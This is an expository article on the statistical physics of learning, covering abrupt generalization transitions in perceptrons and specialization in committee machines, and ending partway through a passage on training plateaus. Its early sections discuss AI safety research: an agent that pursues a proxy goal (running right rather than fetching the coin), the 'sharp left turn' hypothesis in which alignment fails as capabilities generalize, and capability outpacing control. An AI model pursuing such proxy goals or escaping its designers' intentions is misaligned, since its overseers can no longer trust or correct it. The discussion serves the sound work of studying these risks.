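# What statistical physics of learning predicts about abrupt shifts in learned objectives

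## How statistical physics describes learning, and what a shift in learned objective means

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its many small parts. It explains, for instance, why water freezes at a definite temperature although no single molecule has a freezing point. Since the 1980s physicists have applied the same mathematics to neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) traces this work to John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory, which Daniel Amit and colleagues solved exactly a few years later, and to Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 theory of learning from examples.

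The calculations showed that learning can be abrupt. In some model networks, performance improves only slowly as training examples are added, then jumps from poor to perfect when the number of examples passes a threshold. These exact results apply to very simple networks, which the theory treats as infinitely large. AI safety researchers want to answer the harder question of whether the goals of the far more complicated networks in actual use, and not only their skill, can change just as abruptly, and whether anyone could predict the change.

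### Loss as energy, noise as temperature

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. A physical system tends toward low energy, but heat keeps its particles moving, so they don't settle completely. Similarly, a network in training tends toward low loss, while randomness in the procedure keeps its weights moving. The randomness arises because the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives a dictionary between the two fields. Its main entries, slightly adapted, are as follows.

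| Physics | Learning | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loss | What the system tends to lower |
| Particles | Weights | The many small parts that interact |
| Temperature | Noise in training | What keeps the system from settling completely |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the number of weight settings that behave alike | What favours common solutions over rare ones |

In the simplest version of the theory, training runs until the weights reach thermal equilibrium. The probability of finding the network at a particular setting W of its weights is then

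P(W) = exp(−E(W)/T) / Z

where E(W) is the loss, T is the temperature and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Settings with low loss are more probable, and the lower the temperature, the stronger the preference. Real training fits this formula only loosely: Huang and Deng point out that the noise in stochastic gradient descent varies with direction and with the weights themselves, so it need not lead to any such equilibrium.

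### A student, a teacher and one number

A network with a million weights has far too many possible settings to examine individually. Statistical physics can avoid doing so because most questions about a network do not depend on individual weights. The standard way to show this is the teacher-student model. One network, the teacher, labels a set of inputs. Another network, the student, receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and has to reproduce the teacher's rule. Because the physicist knows that rule, they can measure exactly how close the student has come. In *Statistical physics of inference*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) say they use this setting because it makes exact analysis possible, not because they consider it more correct than others in statistics.

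The oldest example is the perceptron, the simplest neural network. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Suppose that teacher and student are both perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and write B for the teacher's weights and W for the student's. Their overlap is

R = (1/N) B·W

which equals 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if only half of them do, as they would by chance. For random inputs, Kinzel gives the share of new inputs that the student gets wrong as arccos(R)/π. A student with zero overlap is wrong half the time, one with overlap 0.5 a third of the time, and one with overlap 1 never. Two students with quite different weights but the same overlap have the same error rate.

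The overlap R is an **order parameter**, a single number that shows which solution the network has learned. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, which measures how far the atoms have lined up. More complicated networks need several overlaps, but only a few. A **control parameter** is a quantity that the experimenter varies, such as the amount of data, the width of the network, the noise or the training time. The amount of data is usually expressed as the data ratio α, the number of training examples divided by the input dimension N. The difficulty of the problem depends on this ratio because a student with ten times as many weights to determine needs roughly ten times as many examples.

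Physicists then take the **thermodynamic limit**, in which the numbers of inputs, weights and examples all go to infinity while the ratios between them stay fixed. In this limit, two students that train on different random examples from the same teacher end up with the same overlap, much as two very long series of coin tosses have nearly the same share of heads. Physicists call this property self-averaging. They usually assume it and confirm it by simulation, since a rigorous proof can be difficult.

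### Two valleys

The overlap that a student actually reaches depends on a competition. Accurate solutions have few errors, but they are rare among all possible settings of the weights. For weights of ±1 the rarity is easy to count. The number of settings with overlap R grows with N as exp(N s(R)), where the entropy per weight is

s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1+R) ln(1+R) + (1−R) ln(1−R)].

In a perceptron with 1,000 weights, settings with overlap 0 outnumber those with overlap 0.5 by a factor of more than 10^56, and exactly one setting has overlap 1. Unless the data favored other settings, the student's overlap would almost always be close to zero.

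The **free energy** combines both sides of the competition in one score. It adds the cost of a solution's errors to the cost of its being rare:

f(R) = e(R) − T s(R)

where e(R) is the loss per weight. The probability of finding the student at overlap R is proportional to exp(−N f(R)/T), so in a large network even a small difference in free energy is decisive. With 100,000 weights, a difference of one hundredth of T makes one solution e^1000 times as probable as the other. The solution with the lowest free energy dominates. More data raises e(R) wherever the student makes errors, and raises it most where the errors are most frequent.

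In the cases of interest, the free energy f, plotted against the overlap R, has two valleys separated by a hill. The low-overlap valley holds a vast number of mediocre solutions, and the high-overlap valley holds a few very good ones. With little data, the low-overlap valley is deeper. Each added example raises it more than the other, because mediocre solutions make more errors. Above some value of α, the high-overlap valley becomes the deeper one, and the equilibrium overlap jumps from its low value to its high one without passing through the values in between. This jump between separate solutions when their free energies cross is called a **first-order transition**.

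But the hill is still there, so a student that starts in the left valley would have to pass through settings of higher free energy to get out, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. Training can therefore remain for a very long time in a **metastable state**, a solution that is no longer the best. *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) compares this with a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point. With still more data, the hill shrinks and then disappears, and the left valley becomes a slope down into the right one. The value of the control parameter at which this happens is the **spinodal**. If the experimenter takes examples away again, a student in the right valley can stay there after the left has become deeper, so the jump back comes at a different value of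 α, an effect physicists call hysteresis.

A first-order transition thus has two thresholds for a student that starts with no knowledge of the rule. The good solution becomes the best one at the first threshold, but ordinary training reliably finds it only at a later one. Zdeborová and Krzakala connect the first threshold with whether the examples contain enough information to recover the rule, and the second with whether any efficient algorithm can recover it. Between the two, the examples contain enough information, but efficient algorithms tend to get stuck.

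In a **continuous transition**, the curve starts with a single valley at zero overlap, which flattens as the control parameter changes and then splits into two valleys that move apart. The new solution grows out of the old one, so the order parameter rises from zero without a jump. Kinzel's example is a method that looks for the direction separating two overlapping clouds of data points. The direction it finds has no overlap with the true one until the number of points passes a critical value, after which the overlap rises steadily from zero. Training has no metastable state to get stuck in, but it typically becomes very slow near the transition.

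A steep continuous rise and a true jump can look alike on a graph, and real networks blur both. Strictly speaking, no finite network has a phase transition, because its free energy is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, which is always smooth. Kinks and jumps appear only in the thermodynamic limit, as the network's size goes to infinity. Kinzel reproduces simulations with 1,000 inputs in which the two-cloud transition is visibly rounded. Zdeborová and Krzakala warn that much of what computer scientists call a phase transition may be a fast but smooth change.

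Free energy compares solutions but does not describe the path training takes between them. A sudden change during a single run of gradient-based training is a dynamical transition, which can occur without the free energies of the solutions crossing. Kinzel describes networks whose error stays on a plateau for a long time during training and then drops, because the weights stay near a point that attracts them from almost every direction and repels them only weakly along one or a few.

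### Objectives defined by behaviour

A perceptron that sorts inputs into two classes follows a rule, but we wouldn't naturally say it has a goal. Goals become relevant in reinforcement learning, where a system (an "agent") takes actions in an environment and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The reward expresses the objective the designers intend, but the agent does not necessarily learn that objective.

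In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may stop acting competently, for instance by getting stuck or walking into obstacles, or it may keep all its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In their best-known example, an agent was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin by. Running to the right was a **proxy goal**, one that earned the same reward as the intended goal in training but differed from it elsewhere.

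A **learned objective** is the goal that a trained system's behaviour appears to pursue, inferred from what the system does when different goals would lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues formalize this by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour under the new conditions. One treats the agent as maximizing some reward function, and the other treats it as following a mechanical rule with no goal. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour is more probable under the goal-directed explanation. Bayes' rule then assigns a probability to each candidate goal.

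The great advantage of this definition is that it requires no claim about what the agent wants or represents internally. However, the same behaviour often fits several goals. The agent in the game might have been heading right, or heading for the wall that stood beside the coin in every training level, and only further experiments favoured the first reading. The full calculation is also feasible only in very small environments.

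Three things can change suddenly in training: a network's accuracy, its mechanism, and its goal. Accuracy is the share of answers the network gets right. The mechanism is the computation that produces those answers. For example, a network can add numbers by looking up memorized sums or by a general procedure, and its score on the memorized sums would be the same either way. Accuracy, mechanism, and goal can each change without the others. An agent that learns to jump over a pit collects more reward with its goal unchanged. If an agent switched from seeking the coin to running right, its goal would change but its training reward would not.

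Most of the exact results in the statistical physics of learning concern accuracy and mechanism. Both have natural order parameters, because a physicist who has built the teacher can compute the student's overlap with the teacher's rule, or with each of several competing rules. Goals have no ready-made order parameter. Applying the theory to them requires a further argument that a change of mechanism inside the network amounts to a change in what it pursues when different goals call for different behavior.

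### Why suddenness matters for safety

Developers of AI systems mostly rely on testing the current model, fixing what they find, and expecting the next model to be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, calls this assumption "approximate continuity". It assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though not necessarily with calendar time, and it allows occasional jumps if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. The paper cites forecasts of broad benchmark scores that were accurate to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. It also reports finding only a few tasks in the literature on which models had jumped from chance to above 90%. It considers threshold effects the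 most compelling counterargument, for example some degree of coherence in reasoning that unlocks many abilities together, but expects their impact to be small. All of this evidence concerns capabilities, and benchmark scores can rise smoothly while a model's goal changes abruptly, for the same reason that training reward can.

Smooth progress is not necessarily safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a simple inequality to show that if capability grows faster than the means of control, the gap between them widens, however gradual the growth. The paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Abrupt progress, by contrast, removes the chance to notice and respond.

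The best-known claim that goals will fail suddenly is the "sharp left turn" hypothesis, which Nate Soares put forward in *A central AI alignment problem* in 2022. Soares expects that at some point an AI system will begin to perform very well far outside its training conditions, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. At the same point, its alignment, the fit between its goals and its designers' intentions, will prove shallow and fail to carry over. He argues that competence acts as "an attractor well". A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all, but nothing comparable pulls it toward its designers' goals. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, but people developed appetites that were only correlated with it, and once they were intelligent enough they invented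 contraception.

An attractor well resembles a valley in a free-energy curve, though Soares does not provide such a curve or specify an order parameter or a threshold. The hypothesis rests on the analogy and the argument about shared lessons.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the analogy. Pope argues that the human leap came from cultural transmission. A brain makes on the order of a billion learning updates in a generation, but before culture, nearly everything it learned died with it. Once people could pass on even one part in ten thousand, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. AI training does not discard its learning in this way, so it has no similar speedup to gain from preserving more of it. Pope still thinks rapid progress is possible, for example when AI systems take over AI research, but expects alignment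 mostly to survive it.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but remains worried. The optimists' best argument, as Byrnes presents it, is that people find it much easier to say what they want than to bring it about. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against one. A system that has absorbed such preferences could apply them well beyond its current abilities. Byrnes sees autonomy as the crux. If AI systems generate ideas, judge them and build on the results without people in the loop, they will keep creating situations that their training never covered, and their motives may not hold up in those situations. Byrnes guesses that the sharp left turn would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

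## The binary perceptron: a jump to perfect generalization as data grows

The binary perceptron, in which student and teacher both have weights of +1 or −1, is the simplest network for which physicists have calculated a sudden shift. In 1990 Györgyi found that the student's error on new inputs drops to zero when the number of examples per weight passes a threshold. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) reports the same kind of jump from calculations and simulations. Beyond the threshold, in the state physicists call perfect generalization, the student has recovered all of the teacher's weights, so it labels every new input as the teacher would.

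### The free energy at high temperature

The calculation is easiest when training is very noisy, a limit that Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, studied alongside the general case. At a high temperature T, noise drowns out most of the effect of any single example, so the student needs very many of them. Let T and the data ratio α both grow without bound while the effective amount of data, a = α/T, stays fixed. With so many examples per weight, the share of training examples that a student gets wrong is practically the same as the share of new inputs it gets wrong, which is arccos(R)/π. The accidents of the particular training set drop out, and only the overlap R with the teacher matters. Dividing the free energy of the previous section by T then gives

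f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − s(R)

where s(R) is the entropy per weight, as before.

At R = 1 both terms of f are zero, so the perfect student has f = 0 however much data there is. Any other solution dominates only if its free energy is negative.

The valleys and hills of f lie where its slope is zero. The derivative of arccos(R) is −1/√(1−R²), and the derivative of −s(R) is artanh(R), the inverse hyperbolic tangent, so the condition is

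a = π √(1−R²) artanh(R).

The right-hand side is zero at R = 0, rises to a maximum of 2.082 at R = 0.83, and falls back to zero at R = 1. For any a below 2.082, two values of R satisfy the condition. The smaller one is a local minimum of f, where the student generalizes imperfectly, and the larger one is a local maximum that separates this minimum from the perfect student at R = 1. For a above 2.082, no value of R satisfies the condition, and f decreases all the way from R = 0 to R = 1.

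| Effective data a | Overlap R in the poor valley | Error on new inputs | Free energy of the poor valley (perfect student: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| 1.70 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.24 | +0.08 |
| 2.082 | 0.83 | 0.19 | +0.10 |

The two free energies cross at a ≈ 1.70 (Kinzel gives 1.69), where the equilibrium error jumps from 0.30 to 0. The poor solution remains metastable up to the spinodal at 2.08. Its error falls slowly over this range, and a student stuck in it drops from an error of 0.19 to 0 when that solution disappears.

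The hill is a serious obstacle. At the crossing, the top of the hill is at R = 0.96, where f is about 0.055. Probabilities are proportional to exp(−N f), so a student with 1,000 weights is roughly e^55, or 10^24, times less likely to be at the top than at the bottom of either valley.

The jump goes all the way to R = 1 because almost-perfect students have a higher free energy than the perfect one. A student that differs from the teacher in 1% of its weights mislabels 6.4% of new inputs. For small changes, the error grows as the square root of the share of flipped weights, while the entropy grows roughly in proportion to the share. Close enough to the teacher, the added error outweighs the added entropy, so the perfect student is a local minimum of the free energy for every a above zero. A large network that has found the teacher's weights will keep them even if most of the examples are removed,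 although below a = 1.70 the mediocre solution has the lower free energy.

In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung and co-authors compared approximate calculations of this kind with Monte Carlo simulations, which imitate noisy training by making random changes to the weights. The calculations were quantitatively accurate at high temperatures and qualitatively right at low ones. The transition to perfect generalization occurred at all temperatures.

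### Training without noise

At zero temperature the student has to get every training example right, and the amount of data is measured by α, the number of examples per weight. The teacher's N binary weights contain N bits of information and each label provides at most one bit, so the threshold for perfect generalization cannot be below α = 1.

An upper limit takes slightly more work. A student with error ε survives a random example with probability 1 − ε, and survives αN of them with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying by the number of students with overlap R, as *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) does, gives the average number of survivors:

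exp(N[s(R) + α ln(1 − ε)]), with ε = arccos(R)/π.

Once α exceeds about 1.45, the bracket is negative for every R below 1, and in a large network practically no student fits every training example except the one identical to the teacher. Below 1.45, this average is misleading because it can be dominated by a few unusual training sets that enormous numbers of students fit. A typical training set rules out the wrong students at a smaller α.

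To find the typical threshold, physicists average the logarithm of the number of survivors using the replica method, which calculates the average of the n-th power of that number for whole n and then lets n go to zero. This gives a threshold of about 1.249 examples per weight. The last step has no general justification, so for decades this was a prediction and not a theorem. Mathematicians could prove that a transition existed, but their bounds on the threshold were looser. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, an early proof for inputs of ±1, showed that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough to rule out every other student, with a probability that approaches one as the network grows.

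Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, settled the question by proving that the replica formula for the free energy is exact in the thermodynamic limit for a broad family of models in which each label depends on a weighted sum of random inputs. Their proof continuously deforms the learning problem into a much simpler one with a known free energy, and tracks how the free energy changes along the way. The theorem covers the formula but not the figure of 1.249, which they calculated from it numerically, carefully but without formal bounds on the rounding errors.

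### What the data determine and what algorithms find

For a student with 1,000 weights, about 1,250 examples are thus enough to rule out every setting of the weights except the teacher's. Finding that setting is a separate problem, because there are 2^1000 settings, too many to try them all.

The best-understood efficient method is approximate message passing. It keeps an estimate of each weight and of that estimate's uncertainty, and repeatedly adjusts all the estimates to fit the examples better. In large networks, a simple recursion gives its overlap with the teacher after each round. Barbier and colleagues use the fact that this recursion stops changing exactly at the flat points of the free energy. If the algorithm starts with no knowledge of the teacher, its overlap rises until it reaches the poor valley and stops there, even when the perfect solution has a better free energy. It reaches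 the teacher only once the poor valley has disappeared, at about 1.493 examples per weight.

This number is the spinodal of the zero-temperature theory. It had appeared in the physics literature long before, but Barbier and colleagues note that the earlier work attached no algorithmic meaning to it. Another early analysis found metastable states up to at least 1.628 and speculated that methods based on random sampling would fail below that value.

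*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) describes the jump in more detail, with thresholds of 1.154, 1.249 and 1.492.

| Examples per weight | Students that fit every example | What known efficient algorithms find |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.15 | Very many, some of them in a wide connected region | An imperfect student from the wide region |
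| 1.15 to 1.25 | Some besides the teacher, but only in isolated clusters | Students that get some training examples wrong |
| 1.25 to 1.49 | Only the teacher | Students that get some training examples wrong |
| Above 1.49 | Only the teacher | The teacher |

The lowest of these thresholds comes from an approximation known to be unreliable in some respects, and the true value may be somewhat lower. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that at least four algorithms can solve the problem in practice outside a window from roughly 1.0 to 1.5, which agrees with the overall picture.

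Inside the gap, a student that mislabels some training examples can still generalize well. Malatesta and colleagues found such students by running a version of message passing at a positive temperature. These students belong to the same wide region that held exact solutions at lower data ratios. So an algorithm in the gap learns a good deal about the rule but cannot go on to recover it exactly.

It is an open problem whether a better algorithm could close the gap. Barbier and colleagues know of no such algorithm and tend to think none exists. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) compares a network in this hard range to a one-way function in cryptography, because computing the labels from the weights is easy but no known efficient method recovers the weights from the labels.

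In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which binary perceptrons have to satisfy random constraints and there is no teacher. They call an algorithm stable if a slight change in the data changes its output only slightly. They prove that no stable algorithm can find a solution far from all others with a probability above about 0.84, and that a stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution will almost never find an isolated one. This makes it plausible that isolation is also part of the difficulty in the teacher-student problem. It can't be the whole explanation, because above 1.49 the teacher is still an isolated solution, yet message passing finds it because the extra examples have removed the valley that trapped the algorithm.

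### Continuous weights and other tasks

Now let the weights take any real values, with only the overall length of the weight vector fixed. The teacher's rule is of the same form as before, and so is the formula for the error. Only the entropy changes. Up to a constant it becomes ln sin(πε), so at high temperature the free energy is

f = aε − ln sin(πε).

This curve has a single valley for every a. Setting the slope to zero gives its position exactly:

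ε = arctan(π/a)/π.

The continuous student's error starts at ½ with no data and declines smoothly, approaching 1/a when a is large. At a = 1.70, where the binary student's equilibrium error drops from 0.30 to 0, the continuous student's error is 0.34, and at a = 10 it is still about 0.10.

Binary and continuous weights behave differently because of the weight vectors close to the teacher. Exactly one binary vector matches the teacher, so the entropy at zero error is zero, whereas with continuous weights an exact match has probability zero and the entropy falls to minus infinity as the error goes to zero. A student with continuous weights can always get a little closer to the teacher but never matches it exactly, and there is no separate minimum for it to jump to. The gap between the amount of data needed in principle and the amount an efficient algorithm needs also vanishes. For teachers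 whose weights are a mixture of zeros and normally distributed numbers, Barbier and colleagues found that the best possible error declines smoothly, and message passing achieves it at every data ratio.

Standard learning theory would not have revealed the contrast, because its best-known results are upper bounds on the error that decline smoothly as examples accumulate. As *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* points out, a quantity below a smooth bound need not be smooth.

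Jumps can also occur with continuous weights. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights continuous and changes the task. The label alternates between +1 and −1 in stripes as the weighted sum increases, instead of depending only on the sum's sign. Learning is smooth when the stripes are wide, but replica theory predicts a first-order transition when they are narrower than about 1.6 standard deviations of the weighted sum. The model comes from quantum computing, but an ordinary computer can simulate it easily, and the transition is due entirely to the stripes.

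With stripes slightly wider than one standard deviation, the equilibrium jump comes at 3.21 examples per weight. The overlap rises from 0.006 to 0.97, and the error falls from almost exactly one half to 0.19, then declines smoothly. The metastable state lasts far longer here than in the binary perceptron. As the stripes get narrower, the data needed for the equilibrium jump grows only logarithmically, but the data needed to reach the spinodal, where the metastable state disappears, grows exponentially with the square of the number of stripes per unit. For this example, the approximate formula of Benatti and colleagues puts the spinodal at more than ten times the data needed for the equilibrium jump. Between those two points, a typical student that fits every training example does no better than chance on new ones.

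The task also affects the jump when the weights are binary. Barbier and colleagues examined a rule that labels an input by whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. If the cutoff makes the two labels equally common, the best possible error stays at chance until there is exactly one example per weight, the earliest point the counting argument allows. It then drops to zero, so the error curve shows no sign of the coming drop. Message passing stays at chance up to 1.36 examples per weight and recovers the rule fully only at 1.566. Seung and co-authors found a milder jump in a perceptron that outputs the weighted sum itself instead of its sign. This jump occurs only at low temperatures and leads to good but not perfect generalization.

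### The intended rule and the solution that outlasts it

In all of these models, the jump leads towards the teacher's rule. That rule is among those the student can learn, and random inputs eventually rule out every other candidate, so no proxy rule remains for the student to learn instead. The poor solution is a huge collection of students that agree with the teacher somewhat more often than chance, rather than a single competing rule. More data therefore abruptly improves both the student's accuracy and its mechanism.

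For learned objectives, the persistence of the poor solution is more worrying. In the noise-free binary perceptron, an uninformed student needs about 20% more data than the amount that determines the answer. In the striped one, it needs many times more. Within that range, the outcome depends on where training starts. Given the same data, a student that begins near the teacher stays there, while one that begins with random weights remains mediocre. These thresholds are amounts of data, unrelated to the plateaus that some networks pass through during a single run. If a learned objective had the same kind of free energy, with a proxy goal in the valley where training begins, developers could supply enough examples to make the intended goal the better solution and still end up with a system that pursues the proxy.

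## The committee machine: hidden units that specialize after a plateau

A perceptron has a single set of weights. Most networks in practical use also have hidden units, which sit between input and output and can divide up a task. The committee machine is the simplest network in which they do so. It consists of K perceptrons that all receive the same N inputs, and its output is their majority vote. Kinzel stresses that the training examples give the student only the majority vote of the teacher's committee, not the votes of its individual members.

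With little data, or early in training, every hidden unit of the student learns roughly the average of the teacher's units. With more data or training, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. Physicists call this change **specialization**. It changes the student's mechanism and improves its accuracy, and it can be gradual or abrupt.

### The overlap matrix and its symmetry

One overlap no longer describes the student, because any student unit may resemble any teacher unit. Write W_i for the weights of student unit i and B_j for those of teacher unit j. The order parameters are then the K × K overlaps

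R_ij = (1/N) W_i·B_j

together with the overlaps among the student's own units.

If two hidden units swap all their weights, the majority vote stays the same, so the data cannot determine which student unit should match which teacher unit. Before specialization, the overlap matrix has this same symmetry, and all its entries are equal. Afterwards, each row has one large entry, and the units can be numbered so that the large entries lie on the diagonal. If R is the typical diagonal entry and S the typical entry elsewhere, the difference Δ = R − S measures specialization and is zero as long as the symmetry holds. The units can be paired in K! equally good ways, and small random differences in the starting weights or the data determine which pairing the student learns.

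The average comes first because it is cheaper to learn. It consists of N numbers, whereas the full teacher has NK.

### How much data specialization takes

Schwarze and Hertz calculated in 1993 that the hidden units of a large committee machine specialize through a first-order transition, once the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. In *The committee machine* (2018), Aubin, Maillard and colleagues proved the underlying replica formula, apart from one technical assumption. They also compared the best possible student with approximate message passing, the efficient algorithm used as the benchmark for the perceptron.

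For two hidden units with real-valued weights, specialization is continuous and begins at a data ratio α of about 2.04. Below that value, the best estimates of the two units are identical. With weights of ±1, the examples determine the teacher completely from α ≈ 1.54, but message passing begins to specialize only at 1.58 and recovers the teacher exactly only at 1.99.

When the number of hidden units K is large, they specialize abruptly as α, the number of examples per input, increases. A specialized solution first exists at α ≈ 7.17K and becomes the best one at 7.65K. Until then, the error levels off at arccos(2/π)/π ≈ 0.28, the value for a student that has learned only the average of the teacher's hidden units. Message passing stays at this error unless α is at least of order K². With 100 hidden units, 765 examples per input are enough in principle, but message passing needs on the order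 of 10,000.

The unspecialized state is closer to a proxy than anything in the binary perceptron. In this state, the student follows a definite, simpler rule that gives the same output as the teacher on most inputs, and it can keep following that rule long after the data favor the teacher's full rule.

The soft committee machine, a smoother version of the model, shows where the jump comes from. Each hidden unit outputs a continuous value, and the network adds these values instead of counting votes. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, solved this model at high temperature with an S-shaped output function. The control parameter is b = a/K, the effective number of examples per weight, where a = α/T is the effective amount of data defined in the previous section.

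| Hidden units K | b at which the specialized solution appears | b at which it becomes the best | b at which the unspecialized valley disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

Committees with two hidden units specialize continuously as data increases, while those with three or more specialize abruptly. As the number of hidden units K grows, the amount of data per weight at which specialization becomes the better solution rises and then levels off at about 69.1. The unspecialized solution remains metastable beyond that point, and the amount of data per weight at which it becomes unstable keeps growing in proportion to K. With 100 hidden units, it becomes unstable at about 18 times the amount of data at which specialization becomes the better solution.

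Expanding the free energy of Biehl and colleagues for large K and small Δ explains both facts. Per hidden unit, and relative to the unspecialized state, it is approximately

f(Δ) = Δ²/2 − b [Δ²/(8πK) + Δ³/(24π)].

The first term is the penalty for specialized solutions being rare, and the bracket is the gain in accuracy. In a wide network the Δ² part of the gain is negligible, and for small Δ the remaining gain, proportional to Δ³, is smaller than the penalty, which is proportional to Δ². Slight specialization is therefore worse than none, even when strong specialization is better than either. The full formula gives a jump at b = 69.1, where Δ goes from 0 to 0.76 and the error falls from 0.0150 to 0.0089. The unspecialized state stops being a local minimum only when the total coefficient of Δ² turns negative, at b = 4πK.

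If the S-shaped function is replaced by the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones, the gain begins with bΔ²/(4π), whatever the width. It overtakes the cost at b = 2π, and Δ grows from zero without a jump. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) reports this continuous transition and finds the same learning curve beyond it for 10 hidden units as for a million. The function that the hidden units apply therefore determines whether this kind of network changes gradually or suddenly.

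These calculations assume high temperature for convenience, and some of the results change at lower temperatures. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* uses the replica method at finite temperature and again finds a first-order jump to specialization. Without noise, the student goes from poor to perfect generalization at one example per weight. The calculation also shows a jump within the unspecialized state that slightly raises the training error but does not change the error on new inputs, so testing on new inputs would not reveal it.

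### Networks as wide as their inputs

All of these committees have far fewer hidden units than inputs, unlike many modern networks. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which the number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, N, and the number of examples in proportion to N². Below a threshold number of examples, the student learns the teacher's linear part and the best available approximation of its quadratic part, without matching any individual teacher unit. Above it, student units align with teacher units. For a ReLU network with half as many hidden units as inputs and slightly noisy labels, the jump comes at about 5.54N² examples, or 11 per weight.

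ReLU units specialize continuously in the narrower model but abruptly in the wide network. In the wide network, the student can learn the quadratic part as a whole, so matching single units reduces the error only through terms of third or higher order. With S-shaped units there is no quadratic part to learn, and the error stays flat until the transition, then drops.

Specialization also depends on the output weights, which set how strongly each hidden unit affects the answer. *Statistical physics of deep learning*, by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), finds that if all the teacher's output weights are equal, its units all become learnable in a single transition. If the weights take several sizes, the student first learns the units with the largest weights. A continuous range of sizes produces an infinite sequence of transitions, which together make a much smoother curve.

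The second of these papers also covers deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the layer nearest the input specializes first because, in the theory, the second layer can align only once the first has begun to align. Equal output weights again make the change abrupt, with the second layer and the product of the two layers' weights becoming learnable together, while varied output weights smooth the change.

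Neither paper proves its formulas in general, because both derivations use the replica method and assume that the networks' outputs are jointly Gaussian. Simulations with 150 to 300 inputs agree closely with the formulas. Barbier and colleagues also replaced the random inputs with small images of handwritten digits, still labeled by a random teacher. The predictions held except when data were scarce.

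The specialized solution exists, but it is hard to reach. In experiments with equal or discrete output weights, both a random-sampling method and Adam, a standard training algorithm, quickly reached the error of the unspecialized state and then stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with N. Giving the student five times as many hidden units as the teacher lowered Adam's error on this plateau, but Adam still did not get past it. For continuously distributed output weights, the experiments were too small to show whether the same difficulty occurs.

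### The plateau during training

A plateau also appears when data are unlimited. In online learning, the student sees each example once and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error on it. David Saad and Sara Solla showed in 1995 that for a soft committee machine with a very large number of inputs N, the overlaps follow deterministic equations even though the learning process is random. Time t in these equations is the number of examples seen divided by N. When the student and teacher each have three hidden units, there are 15 equations, nine for the overlaps between student and teacher and six for those among the student's units.

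The solutions typically show a fast initial fall in the error, a long plateau, and then a sudden drop. On the plateau the overlaps are close to a symmetric fixed point, a state in which Δ is zero and all the equations stand still. If the student has exactly zero Δ, it stays there forever. If Δ is small but not zero, it grows in proportion to itself:

dΔ/dt = gΔ, so Δ(t) = Δ₀ exp(gt)

where Δ₀ is the initial asymmetry and g the growth rate. The plateau ends when Δ reaches a sizeable value Δ₁, after a time

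t = (1/g) ln(Δ₁/Δ₀).

With Δ₁ close to 1, this is the logarithm of 1/Δ₀ divided by the growth rate.

If N = 10,000 and the student starts with random weights, its initial overlaps with the teacher's units are typically about 1/√N = 0.01. For a growth rate of 0.05, the plateau then lasts ln(100)/0.05 ≈ 92 units of time, or about 920,000 examples. The slope of the error is zero at this kind of fixed point, so the error falls in proportion to Δ².

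| Time t | Specialization Δ | Share of the eventual fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 46 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 69 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 92 | 1.00 | 100% |

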